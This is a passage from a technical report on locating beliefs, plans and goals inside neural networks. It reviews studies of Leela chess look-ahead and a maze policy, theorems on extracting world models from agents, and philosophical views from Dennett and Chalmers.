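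The swaps show that Leela uses information stored at that square, but not that the square holds a variable for the future move. This is because Jenner and colleagues measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the correct move, not whether it switched to a move that a high-level model predicted.

Jenner and colleagues also found a candidate for a belief about what actions do. In 78 of Leela's 360 attention heads, which carry information between squares, the connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers suggest that Leela uses these heads to compute the consequences of future moves. Unlike the box variable in Sokoban, these connections cover moves the network isn't planning to make. But they describe where a piece can go, which is only a small part of what a move achieves.

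In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line of play, counting both sides' moves. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and the importance of each future move's square depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

### When the network doesn't follow its plan

Finding a plan inside a network may not be enough to predict what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from Leela's intermediate layers into its output stage to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the network's final output favoured another. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles.

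Look-ahead still seemed to work in the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Probes could predict the player's next-turn move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. Cutting a single connection that carries information back from that future move also made the correct first move less likely. The late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers altered the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed.

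An analyst who labelled the result of the look-ahead as Leela's decision would therefore predict the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles. Adding a variable for safety might correct many of those predictions, but the analyst would have to know to add it.

Leela also has a separate output that its designers built and trained to predict the result of the game. This output seems an obvious candidate for a utility, though it isn't one that researchers discovered inside the network. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network that proposes moves can therefore choose a move that its own evaluation rates as worse, although the full engine uses both outputs when it searches.

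### A goal, or the location of a goal?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), one of the oldest studies, comes closest to swapping a goal. It examined a network that other researchers had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

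Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Setting a single activation to a high value often drew the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, although it was hard to steer the network to some places. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

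Mini and colleagues also copied the 11 channels from one maze to another. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at a chosen junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. These are interchange interventions, but 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy, because they counted whether the move changed, not whether it became the one that a high-level model predicted. Some swaps shouldn't have changed the move, because both positions of the cheese lay in the same direction.

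Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. In the mouse's causal model, however, the position of the cheese is part of the state, and the utility makes the mouse go there. Copying a new position tests a belief about where the cheese is. To test a utility, a researcher could copy activations from a run where the network seeks the cheese into one where it heads for the corner, without changing its representation of the cheese's position. If the copied activations carry the goal, the network should then go to the cheese.

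| Study | What the researchers found | Possible role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | map of the grid | belief about the state | probes; single-layer swaps had no effect |
| Arghal and colleagues | upcoming moves | plan | probes |
| Bush and colleagues | future steps and pushes | plan | probes and added vectors |
| Jenner and colleagues | future moves | plan | probes, swaps and cut connections |
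| Jenner and colleagues | connections that resemble legal moves | belief about what actions do | mainly the pattern of the connections |
| Mini and colleagues | position of the cheese | belief about the state | visual inspection, swaps and edited activations |

No published study seems to report an interchange intervention accuracy for a goal or an action-effect variable. The maze and grid-world swaps come closest, but both change where things are, not the network's goal or its representation of what its actions do.

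### What competent behaviour reveals about beliefs

Other researchers infer beliefs from behaviour alone. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent adapts well enough to a wide range of interventions, one can infer a causal model of its environment from its choices.

Suppose a mouse on a floor without ice chooses left or right and can't see the cheese. A lamp is lit on one side, and its position may influence where the cheese appears. The experimenter lights the right-hand lamp, moves the cheese to the right with probability α, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The mouse knows about these interventions and always chooses the better side. If p is the probability that the cheese would have been on the right anyway, the mouse goes right when

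α + (1 − α)p > 0.5

If the mouse switches from left to right at α = 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it switches at α = 1/6 when the left-hand lamp is lit, the same calculation gives p = 0.4. We would then know from the mouse's choices alone that the lamp affects where the cheese appears, and by how much.

Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this procedure with many combinations of interventions. If the agent always chooses optimally, the procedure recovers the causal graph and probabilities for all variables that influence the utility, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall.

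For the theorem to apply, the analyst must know the agent's utility and start with a set of environment variables that includes all common causes. The agent must cope with interventions on all of these variables, and its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. The mouse's choice of side meets this last condition because it doesn't move the cheese, but the icy floor would violate it because the mouse's move affects where the mouse lands. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.

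### From changing the environment to changing the goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. Here the environment's rules stay fixed and the experimenter changes the goal. The agent sees the full state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and can pursue goals made up of several steps. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

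√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes its first action. For example, we could ask an agent on icy ground to have either at most 70 or more than 70 of its next 100 moves succeed. Each option starts with a different action, so the first action shows which one the agent chose. That choice indicates which outcome is more likely. We can vary the threshold to estimate how often a move succeeds.

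If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. Researchers can therefore extract an accurate model even from an agent that often fails, if it can pursue long enough goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes provides no information about these probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

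The 2024 theorem is closer to the causal definition of agency because it concerns agents that adapt when the environment's mechanisms change. An agent that can pursue many goals under fixed mechanisms may need less causal knowledge. For instance, if two features of the environment always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone intervenes on one of them.

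### Where is the model, and in whose variables?

These theorems show only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. They don't show that the agent has the beliefs that probes and swaps have struggled to establish. Suppose we replaced the mouse that can't see the cheese with a table listing the best side for every lamp position and every value of α. The table would switch at the same points, and we could recover the same probabilities from it, though no entry stands for p. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, likewise notes that the 2024 theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all.

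The recovered model also uses the variables the analyst chose. We described the cheese as being on the left or the right, and found that it is on the right with probability 0.2 when the right-hand lamp is lit and 0.4 when the left-hand lamp is lit. Another analyst could describe it as being on the lit or the dark side, and would conclude from the same switches that it is on the lit side with probability 0.2 when the right-hand lamp is lit and 0.6 when the left-hand lamp is lit. Both models are correct. A network that produced this behaviour might use either pair of variables or neither, and we couldn't tell which from its choices.

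Richens and colleagues state that their method recovers the environment's true dynamics, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. It would recover the agent's own model if we instead assumed that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. The chess results show that this assumption can fail, since Leela may find a winning line and then play something else. The method could then underestimate what the network represents, while a probe might still find the winning line.

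Richens and colleagues also warn that it may be circular to use interventions on activations to show that an agent has a world model. These tests rely on the agent responding sensibly when someone changes its representation of the world, and by the 2024 theorem, an agent that responds well to enough changes must already have a causal model. The objection is weaker when researchers are trying to locate a particular variable, because a swap can succeed in one place and fail in another. But they still have to decide which variable to look for. In all the network studies described here, the researchers started with concepts from the game, such as squares, boxes, moves and cheese.

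## Can variables found in a network replace the analyst's choice?

The causal definition of agency needs a set of variables, and interchange interventions can test whether a network uses a proposed variable. The results of such tests might settle which variables belong in the model. This report introduces the test below as an illustration, and no published study seems to have run it.

### A test with controls and a goal

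Suppose a network moves a cursor by pressing a left or right key. Its input encodes whether the controls are normal or reversed (M) and whether the goal is on the left or right (G). After training, the network always presses the key that moves the cursor towards the goal. It presses the right key if the controls are normal and the goal is on the right, or if the controls are reversed and the goal is on the left.

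M and G describe mechanisms. The controls determine how the cursor's position depends on the key, and the goal determines how the reward depends on the position. If the network has a variable for each, a researcher can change the network's representation of a mechanism without changing the mechanism itself.

Suppose the base input has normal controls and the goal on the right, while the source input has reversed controls and the goal on the left. The correct action for both is to press the right key.

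| Copied from the source | Key if the layer holds M and G | Key if the layer holds only a finished choice |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | right | right |
| M | left | right |
| G | left | right |
| both | right | right |

When two inputs differ in both M and G, a layer that passes on only the finished choice has the same activations for both. Swapping them can't change the output, however flexible the alignment map, so the result never matches the prediction. Random pairs of inputs are less informative, because if we copied the finished choice and called it M, the result would still match the prediction for the half of all pairs in which the goal is on the same side.

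This guarantee no longer holds if the layer also contains traces of M and G that the network doesn't use, because a map could then create a parasite feature. The researcher would still need a nonsense control, such as checking whether the same kind of map can make the cursor's colour reverse the key.

### Is M a belief or a goal?

Even if every swap works as predicted, the key presses don't show which variable is a belief and which is a goal, because changing either one reverses the key. After we copy M into the base run, the network may represent the controls as reversed and still be aiming for the right, or it may represent them as normal and be aiming for the left. Knowing that M tracks the statement about the controls doesn't tell us which is true, since a network could cope with reversed controls by reversing its goal.

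A second output can separate the controls from the goal. Suppose the network also predicts which way the cursor would move if someone pressed the right key. That prediction depends on the controls but not on the goal.

| Copied from the source | Key the network presses | Predicted move for the right key |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | right | right |
| M | left | left |
| G | left | right |
| both | right | left |

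If copying M changed the key the network chose but not its prediction, M would look more like a goal. But the same result could occur if the network kept one record of the controls for choosing and another for predicting, so it would be harder to interpret than a change in both outputs. The prediction question must also specify a key. If the network predicted the result of whichever key it chose, it would always predict a move towards the goal, and the prediction would depend on G instead of M.

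Rajcic and Søgaard object that tests of a network's internal states depend on the meaning researchers give those states. The key presses alone support their objection, but when the second output is included, one choice of meaning leads to wrong predictions.

### Does the network value the position for its own sake?

To label variables as decisions and utilities, the researcher also needs a counterpart to the tests for terminal edges. Suppose the input can specify that every square gives the same reward. The controls then don't affect the reward, so a network that values position only for its reward should use a default key, and copying M should no longer change the key. If copying M still reverses the key, the network either values the position itself or follows a fixed rule that ignores the reward.

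The other test disconnects the key from the position. If the researcher states in the input that the controls are disconnected, copying G should have no effect. The researcher could also copy the "disconnected" value of M from another run without changing the input.

Both tests require a network that has learned what these statements mean. If the reward was always at the goal during training, nothing taught the network about equal rewards, so its failure to respond would be weak evidence about what it values.

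A deeper problem is that the network's weights are frozen, so its overall rule for turning these statements into a key never changes. If the analyst treats the statements as observations, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent, as with the frozen mouse that sees the cheese. The network counts as an agent only if the analyst treats them as information about mechanisms to which the policy adapts. The analyst can't use swaps to choose between these treatments, because both predict the same results.

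The analyst therefore still has to supply several things:

- **The candidate high-level model.** Someone has to think of M and G before testing them.
- **The class of maps.** An unrestricted map can match a network to rival models.
- **The inputs.** If the controls were normal in every run, no swap could change M.
- **The variables of the outside world.** The definition concerns the consequences of actions, and the network's activations don't specify which consequences to include.

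### Can an algorithm propose the high-level model?

Most methods for learning abstractions rely partly on human choices. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) reports that interpretability researchers typically supply the high-level model as a hypothesis, and that methods for learning high-level variables from data often can't single out one answer. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes a setting in which domain experts specify the map because the map defines the quantities of interest.

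In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements alone. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. For example, neurons 1 and 2 might feed one factor, which influences neurons 4 and 5, while neurons 2 and 3 feed another, which influences neurons 5 and 6.

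| Neuron | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 |

We can recover the factors from this table. Neuron 2's pattern is the other two combined, so two factors are enough. Neurons 1 and 3 each feed a single factor, and neurons 4 and 6 each respond to a single factor. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. They prove four results:

- If a system has this structure and the factors have no noise of their own, the model of the factors is an exact transformation of the low-level model, whatever the distribution of the low-level noise.
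- If every factor has an anchor among its inputs and another among its outputs, the wiring determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order.
- If each factor is also a weighted sum of its inputs, its values are fixed up to a change of scale and zero point. Without some such condition, any invertible relabelling of the values would fit equally well.
- If none of the learned equations can magnify a small change without limit, a linear function of the training objective bounds the mismatch between the learned model and the real system.

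The first result covers interventions that set neurons to constants. Fixing every neuron that feeds a factor also fixes the factor, while fixing only some of them changes the factor's equation.

To recover the wiring from data, the method also needs measurements of all common causes and the correct number of factors. It allows a neuron to belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction doesn't. But it needs anchors, so it can't recover fully distributed variables. In the adding network with hidden units P + z and P − z, both variables depend on both units, so neither has an anchor. In an ordinary fully connected layer, nearly every unit has some effect on every unit in the next layer, so patterns like those in the table can hold only approximately.

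In simulations where the theory allows recovery up to scale and zero point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because correlations stayed fairly high even when the researchers randomly mixed the true factors together before comparing. In six of the settings, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 with mixing and from 0.73 to 0.93 without it.

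Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to judge whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. They recorded all 96 hidden units in ordinary runs and in runs where they replaced one unit's value with its value on another input. They did not give the method the concepts they expected to find. The learned factors' agreement with those concepts averaged 0.72 on a measure that detects non-linear relationships, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7, though the scores for individual concepts were uneven.

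| Concept | Best agreement with a learned factor |
|---|---|
| divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.14 |

The networks seem to represent divisibility by 2, but the evidence that they represent divisibility by 3 is weak. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the network solves the problem in some other way. They leave it to future work to test whether changing a learned factor changes a network's output as the learned model predicts.

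They also identified the factors by comparing them with concepts they had thought of beforehand. For the cursor network, the method could at best return two unlabelled factors. The wiring would help label them, since M feeds both the key and the prediction while G feeds only the key. But a researcher would have to know that the prediction was worth including.

### Measuring goal-directedness over hidden states

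MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input. No one seems to have published an attempt. In the closest work, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from a model's activations and judged the model's moves against it.

The result would depend on which activations the analyst included. MEG is 0 for any target that the system's actions can't affect, so the target can't consist only of activations computed before the key press. It can consist of later activations, but if these record which key the network pressed, the score is as uninformative as it would be if the target were the network's own actions.

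It is better to combine an outside outcome with earlier activations. Suppose all four combinations of M and G are equally common. If the target is only the cursor's new position, the network scores 0, because it moves the cursor left and right equally often and a fixed preference for one side doesn't predict which way it will go. If the target also includes an activation that records G, a utility function that rewards a match between position and activation predicts every key press, and the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The activation supplies a goal that the analyst had not measured. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about instruction-following agents, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only if the target includes the instruction.

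Now suppose another network ignores the goal and moves right on a blue background and left on a grey one. If the target combines the new position with an activation for the background colour, this network also scores 0.69. With enough activations in the target, any deterministic network gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions to exclude trivial goals, but a utility function for matching the colour is as simple as one for matching the goal, so the analyst would still have to decide which activations may define a goal.

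### Are beliefs and goals real patterns?

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. With 25% wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, and with half wrong, there is no saving.

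Predicting a system's behavior from beliefs and desires can save far more calculation. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by one simple rule. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells, but it is much quicker to work out what a good chess player would do.

On this view, beliefs and goals don't have to be separate parts of the system. Dennett holds that behaviour can have a rational order without a matching order in the process that produces it, so a failed search for M and G would not show that the cursor network lacked beliefs and goals. He also argues that such patterns have causal effects. For example, when a restaurant's sign offers a free lunch, how passers-by understand the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than its lettering does.

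Dennett accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Two accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires might each predict her behavior well overall, yet lead to different predictions about some of her most important decisions. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs, so the choice between them is practical and depends on how much work each takes to use and how serious its mistakes are.

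In the cursor network, "reversed controls change a belief" and "reversed controls change the goal" compress the record of key presses equally well, so both would count as real based on that record alone. If the record also includes the predicted moves and the results of swaps, one account may compress it better than the other. Researchers can collect this extra data much more easily from a network than from a person. For networks, it makes sense to conclude that two accounts are equally real only after such experiments have failed to favor one of them.

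### Reading beliefs and goals from activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal workings. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system that represents a war may believe that a war has started or have war as its goal. He proposes "thought logging", which would list a system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities over time, and expects the work to take decades.

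According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on what the state correlates with (information), how it affects later processing and behaviour (use), or both. Probes test for information, and swaps test for use.

One principle based on use is that a system desires an outcome if its actions would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This principle can't separate M from G by itself. A system that presses the left key might want to go right and believe the controls are reversed, or want to go left and believe they are normal. The predicted move helps because it gives separate evidence about the belief.

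Chalmers thinks probes suit beliefs better than goals. To train a probe, researchers need the right answer for each example. They know where the pieces are on a game board, but usually not what the network's goal is. This may help explain why studies have found maps and plans inside networks but no learned utility.

Another possible reason follows from his distinction between active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, and standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. If a network has the same goal on every input, that goal may exist only in the weights, where activations from another run can't change it. The cursor network avoids this problem only because its goal is part of its input.

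The features that sparse autoencoders find mostly correspond to single concepts instead of whole beliefs or goals. The reasoning a model writes out before answering may include explicit descriptions of its goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of the computation behind the answer.

Even with a complete log, the analyst would still need outside variables. According to the most popular theories, what a state represents depends partly on the system's environment. If someone connected an identical network to a crane, the activation that tracked the cursor's controls might represent the crane's controls instead. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or settling for content that depends only on internal states. The causal definition of agency requires the facts about the environment.

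### Which rule should select the description?

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's view could become a rule for choosing a frame, which would favour frames with more predictive or explanatory power. They call for research that compares such rules.

If we choose variables only by how well they predict, we end up with too much detail. A complete record of a network's weights and activations predicts its output perfectly without mentioning goals. Dennett avoids this by also counting the effort that prediction takes. Chalmers accepts several kinds of explanation at once, since one based on the algorithm may predict better, while one based on beliefs and goals gives reasons and supports generalisations. The best choice of variables also depends on what we want to predict. If nobody will ever reverse the controls, a model without M is simpler and just as accurate.

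Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's physical states. This simplicity rule counts against an eight-layer alignment map. But parasite features need only a simple linear map, so a short program doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable.

A causal measure might seem to depend less on anyone's purposes. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete one. He measures this with effective information. An experimenter sets the system's state at random, with every state equally likely, and calculates how many bits the next state reveals about the one that was set.

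Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it stays where it is. Its effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits. If we merge states 1, 2 and 3, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. If we chose variables by maximising effective information, we would therefore choose the two-state description.

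The gain comes from the assumption that every state is equally likely. If we set the four detailed states equally often, the system is in the merged state three quarters of the time. The coarse description also gives 0.81 bits if we keep those proportions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the overall gain disappears when states have the probabilities they have in practice, though the other causal measures it tested still showed gains. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal probabilities. It adds that the calculation requires knowing how to merge the states, so effective information can only rank candidates that the analyst supplies.

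Effective information can also favour a variable without a well-defined effect. Suppose state 3 now has a 10% chance of moving to state 4. The effect of putting the system in the merged state then depends on whether it is put in state 3, yet the coarse description still scores higher, with 0.89 bits against 0.73. Eberhardt and Lee make this objection in *Causal Emergence* (2022), arguing that Hoel's account produces variables that, like total cholesterol, have ambiguous interventions. They also show that dropping variables and then merging states can give a different model from merging first. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) treats the reliance on effective information as a flaw in the original theory, but because the measure underestimates the gains from coarse descriptions.

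Effective information gives a reason to keep M and G separate in the cursor network. Setting both at random determines the key and the predicted move, which is 2 bits, while setting only a finished choice determines the key, which is 1 bit. But the measure can't assign the labels that the causal definition needs, because the score is still 2 bits if we call M the goal and G the belief, or if we replace G with the chosen key.

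For questions about agency, it is better to start with the interventions whose results someone needs to predict. A person who may reverse the controls needs a description that includes M, and a person who may move the goal needs one that includes G. The analyst can then use experiments to rule out descriptions that predict those results badly, and choose the simplest of the rest. This partly answers Kagan and colleagues, who object that frame-dependence makes agency a matter of perspective. People may care about different interventions, but once they agree on a list, they can test which descriptions fail.
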